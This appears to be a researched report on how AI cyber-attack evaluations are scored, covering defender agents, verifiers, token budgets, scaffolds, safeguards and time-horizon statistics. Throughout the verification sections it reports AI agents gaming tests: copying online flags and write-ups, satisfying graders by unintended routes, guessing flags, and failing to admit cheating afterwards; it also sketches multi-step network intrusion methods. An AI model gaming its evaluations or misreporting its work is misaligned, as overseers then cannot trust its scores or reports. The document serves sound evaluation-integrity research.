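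Passwords explain much of this result. Opus 4.6 changed the company's account passwords before two of the attacks began, and it lost only two machines in one and three in the other. Alias2-mini left the original passwords on the company's security tools. Across both defenders, the attacker took over the defender's computer-management software in eight of the ten attacks on this network and used it to control the machines. Defensive software often has broad access to every machine, so including it in a range adds targets for the attacker as well as obstacles.

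Some of the defenders' work backfired. A script that Opus 4.6 used to secure the Windows machines left behind a readable password, which the attacker found and used. In another run, the defender noticed the break-in within 21 minutes but lost four machines and caused five problems through overly aggressive hardening.

In one attack on the military network, the attacker made more than 80,000 attempts to guess passwords but took no machines. The defender never noticed the attack; the network's segments and firewalls kept the attacker out. The study counts this as a successful defence, but the success was entirely due to hardening. Before crediting the defender, evaluators need to check that its actions affected the outcome.

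The time limit raises a similar doubt about the other military results. In the team's earlier work, an unopposed attacker needed about four hours to take over the technology company and about 48 hours, spread over several sessions, for the military network. The attackers in the June study had five and a half hours, so they would probably have failed against the military network even if nobody had defended it.

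Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would not have helped the attackers, which had run out of new approaches and were repeating the same scans. That may be true of those runs, but the earlier attacker eventually got through. The 48 hours also weaken the most striking result in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, in which an attacker took all 16 machines in the military network when there was no defender and none when there was one. That comparison is fair only if the attacker had about as much time against the defender. Runs of equal length with and without a defender would settle the question.

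The two networks differ in more than layout, which also weakens the claim that layout alone decides the outcome. The builders of the technology company's network had set passwords on its machines in advance, and lateral movement was easy once an attacker had found them. Two networks are too few to show how much of the difference in outcome comes from segmentation and how much from passwords.

### How the tests represent detection and response

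The three sets of experiments give the attacker very different opponents:

| Test | What could notice the attacker | What could act against it | What the results record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero Energy | Automated endpoint protection | The same software, with no follow-up by people or AI | Whether the agent recovered the password hash |
| *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* | An AI agent that regularly checks logs and traffic | The same agent, with administrator access | Flags captured or machines taken over |
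| Balassone and colleagues | An AI agent on a monitoring server | The same agent, which could block addresses, lock accounts and isolate services | Machines taken over and time until detection |

Only the June study measures stealth directly. Defenders took between 8 minutes and more than two hours to notice the attacker, and in three of the 20 experiments they never did. Scanning and large numbers of failed logins usually gave the attacker away. No attacker disguised its traffic or removed its traces, even when imitating a group known for doing so. The attackers that escaped notice seem to have benefited from weak defenders or from using legitimate management software.

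These detection times may not carry over to a working company. If nobody else is using a network, almost any unusual connection is suspicious. In a real office, employees mistype passwords and administrators run scans, so the same alerts would be mixed in with many false alarms. Evaluators could add simulated employees and count how often the defender interrupts their work.

None of the experiments cleanly separates hardening from active defence. The AI defenders did both, and Zero Energy had very little active defence. Evaluators could separate the two by attacking the same network with no defender, with a defender that prepares the network for 30 minutes and then stops, and with a defender that prepares it in the same way and then keeps defending it. The difference between the first two conditions would show the value of hardening, and the difference between the last two would show the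 value of detection and response.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* argues that AI defenders will keep such tests useful for longer because they improve along with the attackers. But if evaluators upgrade both sides at once, a constant score could mean that neither has improved or that both have improved a lot. To measure progress in attack, evaluators would need to test each new attacker against the same older defender, and then against a current one as a harder test.

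## Checking what happened in a run

Every success rate in the previous sections depends on a verifier, the program or person that decides whether a claimed success took place. A verifier can accept a failed attack or reject a successful one. Even an accurate verifier may not show how the agent succeeded, because an agent that copied a flag from a website submits the same string as one that broke in.

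### Flags, traces and transcripts

The simplest verifier compares the agent's string with the stored flag. A match shows that the agent has the flag, but not how the agent got it. In November 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that agents in its tests had found a flag from Cybench, the set of professional-level CTF tasks, in a configuration file accidentally left within their reach. Flag matching can also produce a false failure. An agent that takes control of the target but runs out of budget before opening the right file gets the same score as one that never broke in.

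Other verifiers check for a change in the target, such as a new file or a server that no longer responds. A server may stop responding because the agent exploited the flaw under test or because the agent overloaded it with data, and this check doesn't distinguish between the two causes. It can also miss a success if the change doesn't last. In AgentCyberRange, Liu and colleagues look for a marker file to confirm that an agent controls a machine, and some of their ranges restart machines during the attack. If a restart deleted the marker and the verifier checked only at the end, the agent would get no credit for a machine it had taken over.

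Evaluators can avoid that problem by collecting evidence while the run is live. For one type of web attack in AgentCyberRange, the agent submits a working demonstration, and the verifier checks whether the demonstration can read a random string from the website's database, which the agent can't have memorised. The verifier then checks the page under attack against a list of known flaws and gives no credit for unlisted ones. This causes false failures, since agents found real flaws that the benchmark's builders had not listed, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular AI application. Live checks can also produce false successes if they accept weak evidence. For example, a verifier might count an attack as successful because the agent started a program on the target, without checking that the program can communicate with the attacker.

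A reviewer can see how the agent reached its goal by reading the transcript, which records the agent's commands and their output. But a long run can use tens of millions of tokens, and a tired reviewer could easily miss the one command that downloaded a walkthrough, and so accept a copied solution. A reviewer who knows only the intended solution might also reject an unusual but legitimate one.

Good evaluations combine these checks, because a misleading score can have several causes and each needs a different remedy:

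| Cause | How evaluators can detect or prevent it |
| --- | --- |
| Published solutions in the training data | Compare the score with results on new, unpublished tasks |
| Solutions found online during the run | Restrict internet access and record what the agent downloads |
| A route the builders did not intend | Compare the transcript with the intended solution |
| A flaw in the range | Inspect any success that skips a stage of the attack |
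| A model that accepts its own claim | Have a separate program inspect the target |

### Copied solutions

Training data is the hardest of these causes to identify from a transcript. An agent that has memorized a solution may still carry out every step, and its quick choice of the right weakness can look like expertise. Cutting off internet access doesn't solve this, because the model has already learned the answer. New challenges help, but an agent with internet access can still look up solutions published since the model's training ended.

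CAISI used a tool based on language models to search its old transcripts for such cases, and people then checked the successful ones. Hamin and Edelman describe the results in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. They define cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the test is supposed to measure and how the evaluators built it. They call it "solution contamination" when the agent looks up the solution, and "grader gaming" when the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task.

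On Cybench, the tool found four cases in which a model succeeded by finding a flag or walkthrough online, three by OpenAI's GPT-5 and one by the older o3. These made up 0.3% of the Cybench transcripts, too few to change the overall results. The tool may have missed others, so Hamin and Edelman call the figure a lower bound.

Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were far more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench flag on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. Some models also weakened their own copy of the target's source code, which had no effect on the real target. A benchmark can therefore produce accurate scores even if models often try to cheat, as long as its flags are hard to guess and models can't change the real target's code.

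Copied solutions had a much larger effect in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. Before testing AI defenders, the researchers had agents attack Dante, a practice network from the training company Hack The Box, with 15 machines and 27 flags. A team of agents running Claude Opus 4.6 claimed 19 flags in just over eight hours. The researchers then examined the run and found that the agents had retrieved public write-ups of the network. They verified only 14 of the flags as legitimate.

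After the correction, the team's score was 14 flags, the same as a single Opus 4.6 agent's, so the apparent advantage of working as a team disappeared. The corrected score may still overstate the team's ability if a write-up for one flag also revealed something about the network that helped with others.

The researchers then added instructions against cheating. They say this reduced it, but they don't report how often it happened before and after. They still recommend isolating the network or automatically tracking where each solution came from, which is sensible because an agent may not follow instructions.

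### When an unintended route still counts

Grader gaming affected CAISI's results more than copied answers did. CVE-Bench asks agents to exploit a particular known vulnerability in a web application, and the scoring program checks for an effect on the server. On CAISI's internal version of the benchmark, several models caused the required effect without using the vulnerability. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to trap the server in an endless loop with a specially constructed request, but it overloaded the server with random data instead.

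At least 4.8% of the transcripts contained a success of this kind. Because the transcripts include failed attempts, the share of successes that were invalid was higher. For example, if a model appeared to succeed in 20% of its attempts, and 4.8% of all its attempts were invalid successes, almost a quarter of its successes would be false. The problem was concentrated in a few of the 15 tasks, where several models found the same loopholes. Repairing those tasks would therefore help more than warning each new model. *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that two major fixes to its benchmark lowered agents' success rates.

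Overloading a server takes little skill and is poor evidence that a model can exploit the vulnerability in question. It is still a real form of attack, and a website outage harms a company whichever weakness the attacker used. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, argues that a measurement's validity depends on whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood.

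An unintended route is still evidence of skill if the agent had to find and exploit a weakness that a real target could plausibly have. The unlisted flaw in ComfyUI clearly meets this standard, and it may have been harder to find than the flaws that earned points. Reading a walkthrough of Dante doesn't meet it, because no one publishes a walkthrough of a company's private network. Looking up a public description of a known software flaw is a borderline case. Real attackers do that all the time, so it should count in a test of whether an agent can break in, but not in a test of whether it can work out the attack itself.

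Flaws in the range need the same judgment. In one early experiment in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attacker and the defender ran on the same management computer. The attacker read the defender's instructions, found administrator passwords in them, and used them to bypass the defences. Recognising and using stolen passwords is a useful skill, but the attacker could find these only because of how the experiment was set up. The researchers moved the two agents to separate machines. Zero Energy's router error was subtler because it removed one obstacle and left most of the attack intact.

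Evaluators can often report two scores, one for successes by any realistic route and one for successes by the intended route, much as Cheng and colleagues did for ExploitGym.

### Finding the runs that need a closer look

Reading every transcript is too slow for large evaluations, and reading a small sample is likely to miss rare cheating. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends using language models to choose which transcripts people should read. CAISI started with model reviewers that were deliberately oversensitive and flagged, for example, any internet search. People then read the flagged transcripts and refined the rules. CAISI also combined the verdicts of several models, because a single model occasionally flagged legitimate runs or missed cheating.

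The reviewing models initially marked many legitimate solutions to CTF tasks as suspect because puzzle designers hide flags in so many ways. The models became much more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution and told them whether the attempt had succeeded. Reviewing models would not have that help in a range with no planted route, such as Zero Energy.

CAISI's instructions caused some of the trouble. It had not told models not to look up Cybench flags online. On CVE-Bench, it had told them not to look up more information about the vulnerability, although it considered downloading the target's source code reasonable. In its new instructions, CAISI permits the download, forbids looking up exploits, and warns that causing the required effect in another way counts as failure. It also decided to let agents in cyber tests install software packages and visit approved websites, but not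 browse freely. Open internet access is more realistic, and AISI deliberately allowed it in the July 2026 evaluation in which some agents acted on real systems.

When reviewers find a dishonest success, evaluators have to decide how to score it. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 20 succeed honestly, 5 succeed by copying a solution and 75 fail. Its success rate is 25% if the copied solutions count as successes, 20% if they count as failures, and 21% if the evaluators discard them (20/95). Nobody knows how many of those five attempts could have succeeded honestly, so the model's true rate is between 20% and 25%. Repeating the five attempts with the loophole closed would be better than choosing one of these scoring rules.

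AISI still reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations. In July 2026, it said that, to the best of its knowledge, no model had cheated undetected in the results it reported. Reviewers may miss a well-hidden shortcut, but manual review gives much stronger assurance than a flag match alone.

All five models in AISI's study of cheating on cyber tests tried to cheat without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tries to cheat, so evaluators can't correct for cheating by subtracting a fixed amount from every model's score.

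Evaluators also can't rely on asking the model whether it cheated. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, models that had cheated called their behaviour wrong less than half the time when AISI asked them afterwards. CyberScoop reports that the models often didn't mention cheating in their written reasoning either. Searching the transcripts for admissions would therefore miss many cases, so evaluators should look at what the agent did.

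### The trap in partial credit

Many evaluations give points for intermediate milestones, because a long attack can fail in so many ways that the final result alone isn't informative. Partial credit helps show where agents get stuck, but it can give a higher score to an agent that never completes an attack than to one that often does.

Suppose two agents each attempt a ten-step attack ten times, earning one point per step. The first always gets stuck after eight steps, so it scores 80%. The second completes the attack in five runs and stops after two steps in the other five, so it scores 60%. The first agent scores higher even though it never completes the attack.

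Different weights can reverse the ranking. If the last step is worth half of the points and the rest is split equally among the other nine, the first agent scores 44% and the second 56%. No weighting suits every purpose, so evaluators should publish the number of completed attacks and the furthest step each run reached, as well as any average.

An agent can complete many steps of an intrusion without finishing it, because the early steps are often the easiest and the most numerous. It can scan one machine after another without breaking into any. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, completed half of the steps in The Last Ones on average without finishing a run. Points for avoiding damage have a similar weakness, because an agent can earn a high integrity score in CyberPersistBench without installing anything.

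An average over several ranges also hides how much results vary between them. In AgentCyberRange, the best agents took over almost the whole network in some ranges and never got past the entry point in others. A model that can completely take over one kind of network poses a different risk from one that gets a third of the way into all of them, even if their averages are equal.

Milestones also need their own verifiers. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao et al.) gives credit for a checkpoint only if the evidence appeared in something the agent could see, such as a command's output or a service's response, so attempting the right action is not enough.

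### Failure before or after the skill is needed

Shao and colleagues used their checkpoints to find out whether failed runs had tested the intended skill. In their main task, the agent had to find a piece of information and use it two, eight or twenty actions later. They separated failures that happened before the agent found the information from those that happened afterwards, because only the later failures could show a problem with memory.

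Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 10 of its first 15 runs. In nine of those failures, it never found the information, so they aren't evidence of poor memory. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 15.

The researchers later ran the eight-action version many more times, with several kinds of message to the agent, and repeated the experiment with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash. The next table compares the two models when the message contained no useful information. It also shows, across all message types, how often each model finished the task after finding the information.

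| Result | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found the information | 57 of 87 (65.5%) | 90 of 91 (98.9%) |
| Finished the task | 56 of 87 (64.4%) | 40 of 91 (44.0%) |
| Finished after finding the information, all conditions | 205 of 210 (97.6%) | 90 of 249 (36.1%) |

The newer model was much better at finding the information but much worse at completing the rest of the task. It would seem simply worse from the final scores alone. The experiment doesn't show why it failed in the later stages, so poor memory is only one possibility.

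Another task was meant to test how agents respond when a promising approach gives an unclear result twice. None of the 20 relevant runs reached a second unclear result, generally because the agent switched to another approach after the first. Eighteen of the 20 runs succeeded, but this success rate doesn't measure how agents respond to a second unclear result.

Shao and colleagues separately counted runs that ended because the test software broke down. Seven of the 276 planned runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash ended this way, including five in the group that received the uninformative message. Counting them as the agent's failures would have made the helpful message look better than it was. The researchers left the broken runs out, and their conclusion about the older model held whether they assumed that all five runs with the uninformative message would have found the information or that none would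 have.

### Failures of planning and recovery

Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of failure in more detail in a Canadian study, *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*. They used the same kind of system as Mamun and colleagues' earlier experiment on Windows networks, with two attack scenarios and three levels of planning help. For each combination of model, scenario and level of help, they chose the run that made the most progress. Five language models then read the full record of that run, and each chose the main obstacle from a list of seven categories.

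Complete sets of judgments were available for 23 runs by the four models with the best coverage. In those runs, the category with the most votes was:

| Main obstacle | What it means | Runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning and strategy | The plan left out a necessary step or relied on an unchecked assumption | 11 |
| Action execution | The plan could have worked, but the agent got a command, tool or account wrong | 6 |
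| Recovery and adaptation | The agent saw useful evidence of failure but didn't change its approach | 2 |
| Tie between planning and another category | | 4 |

The other four categories were misunderstanding the current state of the attack, faults in the validator or the surrounding software, problems with the environment, and "other". None of them alone received the most votes from the judges in any run. Planning was first or tied for first in 15 of the 23 runs, but the judges often disagreed, and at least four of the five chose the same category in only 12 runs.

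Poor recovery was more common than the table shows, because each judge could name only one main obstacle. The judges also assessed separately whether the agent had adapted meaningfully, for example by testing a different explanation for the failure. In 92 of 115 judgments (80%) across the same 23 runs, they found that it had not. Agents often assumed that a password for one part of the network would work in another, and when it didn't, they tried the same password with a different tool. By contrast, when Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't extract stored passwords in one run, it tried guessing them instead and completed the attack.

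In the harder scenario, no agent given an expert's list of ten tasks reached the last three, so none reached the end of the attack. Partial credit would still have given these agents points for several earlier tasks.

These counts don't show how often each failure happens in general. Lohrasbi and colleagues chose the best runs, and agents that made less progress may fail for other reasons. The judges were language models, and no human experts checked their diagnoses.

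The study shows that using a model to check results is risky, because the model can accept weak evidence of success. After each attempt, a validator read the evidence and decided whether the agent should continue, try again or stop. Some validators accepted the creation of a file, or text that a command had merely printed, as proof that an attack step had worked. The validator used the same model as the agent, so the two could share a mistaken assumption. Across all 29 runs with complete sets of judgments, including those by two other models, the validator or the software around the agent was identified as contributing to the problems in 124 of 145 judgments (86%).

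Another model rated how cautious the validators' explanations were, from 0 to 1. Explanations of failures averaged 0.92 and explanations of successes averaged 0.70, which suggests that validators were more likely to overstate a success. The ratings don't show how many of the validators' verdicts were wrong, because the researchers had no human verdicts for comparison.

Lohrasbi and colleagues warn that an outcome may not have been independently verified even if the validator accepted it. Wrongly marking an early step as successful can do more damage than a wrong final score, because the agent then bases its next steps on access it doesn't have. A small program that tried to log in with the stolen password, or looked for a random value on the target, would catch many of these errors before the agent continued.

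## How budget, tools, safeguards and repeated runs change the score

AISI allowed Claude Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens for each of its ten runs at The Last Ones, and the model finished three. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the range with a budget below 30 million tokens, so the same model would have finished none with a limit of 25 million. Two scores are therefore hard to compare unless the evaluators describe both set-ups.

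### Token budgets

AISI has used three main token limits:

| Limit per run | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| 2.5 million | Easier CTF tasks, and the main estimates of time horizons |
| 50 million | Practitioner-level and expert-level CTF tasks |
| 100 million | Cyber ranges |

Evaluators can study many token limits with one set of runs. They let each run continue to the highest limit, record how many tokens it had used when it succeeded, and plot the share of runs that had succeeded by each point. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* draws its curves this way. This works only if the agent would act the same way under a tighter limit, which may not be true if it knows how much budget it has left. If the curve is still rising at the highest limit, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

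AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports results from private tasks at AISI and Irregular. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed, while older models gained less. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

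Success rates on AISI's tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, gaining another 10 points would take a budget of about 180 million tokens.

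AISI's paper on its two ranges, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, found that seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 completed more steps with larger token budgets, with no plateau. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview was also still gaining steps at 100 million tokens. The evidence for the newer checkpoint is mixed. AISI said in May that larger budgets would probably still improve performance on the ranges, but *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that this checkpoint's average number of steps had levelled off. The checkpoint finished 6 of 10 runs in AISI's tests, so only the unfinished runs could have gained more steps and raised the average.

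On the CTF tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, but the paper's test for improvement is lenient. A curve counts as rising if it is gaining at least one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens.

Unequal token limits can also distort comparisons between model generations. AISI ran GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on The Last Ones with only 10 million tokens, so Mythos Preview's tenfold larger budget explains part of the difference between their final scores and its own. Equal limits don't completely solve the problem, because some models use tokens more efficiently. OpenAI describes Astra as significantly more token-efficient than GPT-5.6 Sol, so Sol can do less work within the same limit.

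Any fixed limit also cuts off the longest tasks first. For each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI took the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. It found that this number rose with the time a skilled human would need, following a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. With an exponent of 1, a task that takes a human twice as long needs twice as many tokens. AISI's examples (thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour) suggest a steeper rise, so these figures are only a rough guide. At Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million would have turned at least half of its successes into failures.

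A single long run is affordable. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. But at $10 a run, running each of the 71 CTF tasks in the inference-compute paper five times would cost about $3,550 per model.

Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. An invented example shows how this can fall and then rise as the limit increases, assuming for simplicity that every run uses its full budget:

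| Token limit | Cost per run | Success rate | Cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 million | $0.40 | 1% | $40 |
| 10 million | $2 | 20% | $10 |
| 50 million | $10 | 25% | $40 |

AISI suggests that evaluators look for the lowest point to avoid overspending. That limit is right for estimating how cheaply someone could carry out an attack, but too low for finding out what the model can do at all, because a limit of 10 million misses a fifth of the successes in this example. For that purpose, AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether the model has stopped reaching new tasks as the limit rises.

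### What the scaffold adds

The best evidence on scaffolds comes from *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic. *Incalmo* introduces MHBench, a benchmark of 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each. The agent had to copy out important files in 10 of the networks and gain full control of important machines in the other 30. The networks contained known vulnerabilities and had no defenders.

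With an ordinary scaffold, the model has to write every command itself. Singer and colleagues studied the failures of the best such scaffold, which combined a command line with instructions that a security expert helped write. Depending on the model and the network, between 47% and 90% of the agent's commands were unrelated to any route to the target, and many of the relevant ones contained mistakes. The agent also kept the output of every command in its memory, and one command returned more than 30,000 characters of file names.

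Incalmo puts a layer between the model and the network. The model chooses among five tasks: scanning, searching a machine for information, moving to another machine, gaining more privileges and copying data out. Programs that don't use a language model then carry out the task, selecting an exploit from a library if necessary. Other software records what the agent has discovered, works out possible routes through the network, and maintains control of machines the agent has taken over.

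In one network, modelled on the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax, Claude Sonnet 4 first issued a command to scan the network, and a scanning program found vulnerable web servers. Sonnet 4 selected one and another program broke in, but access to that server did not advance the attack. The model then selected a second server and issued a search command, which turned up passwords for the databases. Sonnet 4 made the decisions but never had to write an exploit.

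Singer and colleagues ran Sonnet 4 five times on each network, with and without Incalmo, for up to 75 minutes per run:

| Result for Sonnet 4 | With Incalmo | With the best ordinary scaffold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reached at least one target in at least one run | 37 of 40 networks | 3 of 40 |
| Reached at least one target in all five runs | 28 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Reached every target, counting all runs together | 9 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

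The team then removed parts of Incalmo and tested ten models on ten of the networks. When the models had to choose from 19 low-level actions instead of the five tasks, none succeeded on any network. Without direct access to the records and suggested routes, they succeeded on one to five fewer networks than with full Incalmo. The choice of model mattered less, since even small models such as Claude Haiku 3.5 did well with Incalmo, while larger models with ordinary scaffolds mostly failed.

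Sonnet 4 relied on the programs for much of the skill needed to attack 37 of the 40 networks, so the result doesn't show that it could do so by itself. The programs' developers had also built the networks. In an account of earlier Incalmo results, Anthropic acknowledged that the researchers had made some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, and that threatening real networks would require new ones. In another experiment, Singer and colleagues replaced all five programs with agents running Claude Sonnet 3.5, and the system failed on all three networks they tried. Sonnet 4's result still matters for security because an attacker could also write such programs, and would need to write them only once.

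Newer models may need less of this help. Anthropic later found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete the Equifax simulation in some runs with only a command line, whereas Sonnet 3.5 had needed Incalmo.

Switching between general-purpose scaffolds can make much less difference. In *CyberPersistBench*, Claude Sonnet 5 fully succeeded on 82 of 203 tasks with the basic scaffold and on 86 with Anthropic's Claude Code. With Claude Code, it wrote valid files on about 155 tasks instead of 126, but most of that gain disappeared at the later levels. GLM-5.2 went from 64 tasks to 66. Testing only these two scaffolds could lead an evaluator to underestimate how much scaffolds matter. Using the same simple scaffold for every model is reasonable for comparing them, but estimating the most a model can do also requires tests with specialised tools.

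### Safeguards on and off

Evaluators switch safeguards off for capability tests so that they don't mistake a blocked run for a lack of skill. OpenAI said AISI's set-up in July 2026 was designed this way to measure underlying capability, and that the conditions did not reflect ordinary deployment.

"Safeguards off" can mean different things. A developer can disable a classifier for one tester, but refusal training is part of the model, so a model may still refuse with every classifier off. Evaluators should therefore say which safeguards they removed.

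With all safeguards on, the test measures the product, and the result can be very different for a long attack than for a single script. A single-script test usually involves one request, but an agent makes hundreds, and a classifier may need to stop only one of them to end the run. Suppose an attack requires 20 clearly harmful requests and the classifier independently catches each one 10% of the time. Only about 12% of runs would get past it (0.9²⁰). The attacker's chances would be better if they could rephrase a blocked request and continue, and worse if the developer suspended their account.

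The scaffold can have safeguards too. In *CyberPersistBench*, Claude Code's safety policy blocked all three of Sonnet 5's attempts on six tasks. GLM-5.2 used the same scaffold and had no tasks excluded for this reason, so the effect depended on both the model and the scaffold.

Safeguards can also keep models out of a comparison. Singer and colleagues could not test GPT-5 or OpenAI's "o" series because safeguards in the public interface stopped the models from executing attacks. Excluding these models was better than scoring them zero, but it means the study's best model was the best only among those that safeguards did not block.

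Digital Watch noted that AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5 tested safeguards as well as capabilities. The capability result matters even for a well-guarded product, because models that anyone can download and modify may soon match it. According to Help Net Security, Haigh cites AISI reporting that such models lag the most capable ones by four to six months, and he expects them to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

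### What ten runs can establish

Even with a fixed set-up, the same agent succeeds in some runs and fails in others. The success rate over ten runs may therefore be far from the rate over thousands. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. If evaluators repeated the whole experiment many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

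For small samples, the Wilson interval is a good choice. With *n* runs, an observed success rate *p* and *z* = 1.96, its limits are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The first Mythos Preview checkpoint finished 3 of 10 runs at The Last Ones, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 60% for its success rate. The newer checkpoint finished 6 of 10, which gives an interval of about 31% to 83%. If the two checkpoints were equally good and finished nine of the 20 runs between them, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 37% of the time, so the results are weak evidence that the newer one was better at this range. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, evaluators would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

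A perfect record also leaves some doubt. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in 12 of 12 runs. The exact lower limit is the true success rate at which 12 successes in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time, so *p*¹² = 0.025 and *p* is about 74%. (The 78% given for these runs in the section on hardened networks is a one-sided limit, which allows for the full 5% instead of 2.5%.)

These intervals cover only the chance variation between repeated runs on one range. The router error in Zero Energy was present in every run, so repeating the test a thousand times would have narrowed the interval without correcting for the error. To draw conclusions about networks in general, evaluators need more networks as well as more runs.

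### Success per attempt and success in several attempts

The formula for retrying a single step also applies to whole runs. If an agent has a 30% chance of success in each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 83% in five attempts and 97% in ten. Its chance of succeeding in all five is 0.2%. A headline that a model "solved" a range therefore means little without the number of attempts.

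Evaluators with more than *k* runs can use all of them to estimate the chance of at least one success in *k* runs. They calculate the share of possible groups of *k* runs that include at least one success. For example, if three of ten runs succeed and *k* = 3, there are 120 possible groups and 35 contain only failures, so the estimate is 71% (1 − 35/120).

For a benchmark with many tasks, the average success rate isn't enough to work out the share of tasks an agent will solve at least once in several attempts. If every task has a 30% chance of success on each attempt, five attempts will solve about 83% of them. If the agent always solves the same 30% of tasks and never solves the rest, the share stays at 30%. Evaluators need to publish results for each task to distinguish these cases.

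Incalmo's score of 37 out of 40 counts a network as a success if at least one of five runs reached a target. Sonnet 4 reached a target in all five runs on 28 networks, and in one to four runs on nine others. Its success rate was 93% when counted by network, but only 75% to 88% when counted by run (149 to 176 of 200).

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* uses a stricter rule, counting a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five runs. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task on each run would meet this rule 8% of the time, compared with 41% if one success were enough. On AISI's CTF tasks, newer models had more tasks within reach and solved those tasks more consistently and with fewer tokens.

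An attacker who can try many targets, or the same one repeatedly without being noticed, may need only one success. If a failed attempt alerts the defenders, the success rate per attempt matters more. Extra attempts can't replace a larger token budget when a task needs one long run. Ten runs of 10 million tokens use the same total as one run of 100 million, but all ten would have failed on The Last Ones.

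### Calculating a time horizon

Success rates are hard to compare across sets of tasks with different difficulty. A time horizon puts the result in terms of human work: it is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a stated probability. METR, a non-profit research organisation, developed the method for software tasks. Its usual form is a logistic curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is:

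*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*b*(log₂ *t* − log₂ *h*)))

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, since the formula gives a 50% chance of success when *t* = *h*. The parameter *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Evaluators choose the values of *h* and *b* that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

In an invented example, an agent makes ten attempts at each of four tasks:

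| Human time | Successes in ten attempts | Success rate on the fitted curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 minutes | 9 | 91% |
| 16 minutes | 7 | 68% |
| 64 minutes | 3 | 32% |
| 256 minutes | 1 | 9% |

The best fit is *h* = 32 minutes and *b* = 0.76, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by slightly more than half. Solving the formula for *P* = 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of *h* × 2^(−1.386/*b*), or about 9 minutes, compared with 32 minutes for the 50% horizon.

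The token budget affects the horizon by changing the number of successes. If a lower budget eliminated two of the successes on the 64-minute task and the only one on the 256-minute task, the 50% horizon would fall to about 21 minutes. The 80% horizon would stay close to 9 minutes, because it depends mostly on the shorter tasks. If the agent succeeded in all 40 attempts, the calculation could not produce a meaningful estimate, because the data would fit a horizon of ten hours as well as one of ten years.

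A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work unaided for two hours or do everything an expert does in that time. AISI warns that models struggle with some tasks that humans do quickly, but easily complete others that humans find hard.

### How fast the cyber horizon is growing

AISI estimates 80% horizons from its narrow cyber tasks, using a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI also estimates how long the horizon takes to double by fitting an exponential curve to the results of the most capable models at each date. Its estimate was eight months in November 2025, which it revised in February 2026 to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second.

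Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. In May 2026, AISI said it was unclear whether the results were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend. Two models released close together are not enough evidence to tell.

The horizons of these two models are also very uncertain because the tasks were too easy for them. Only six tasks had an estimated length of eight hours or more, and the longest was 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. As in the invented example with 40 successes, these results give little idea of where the models would start to fail.

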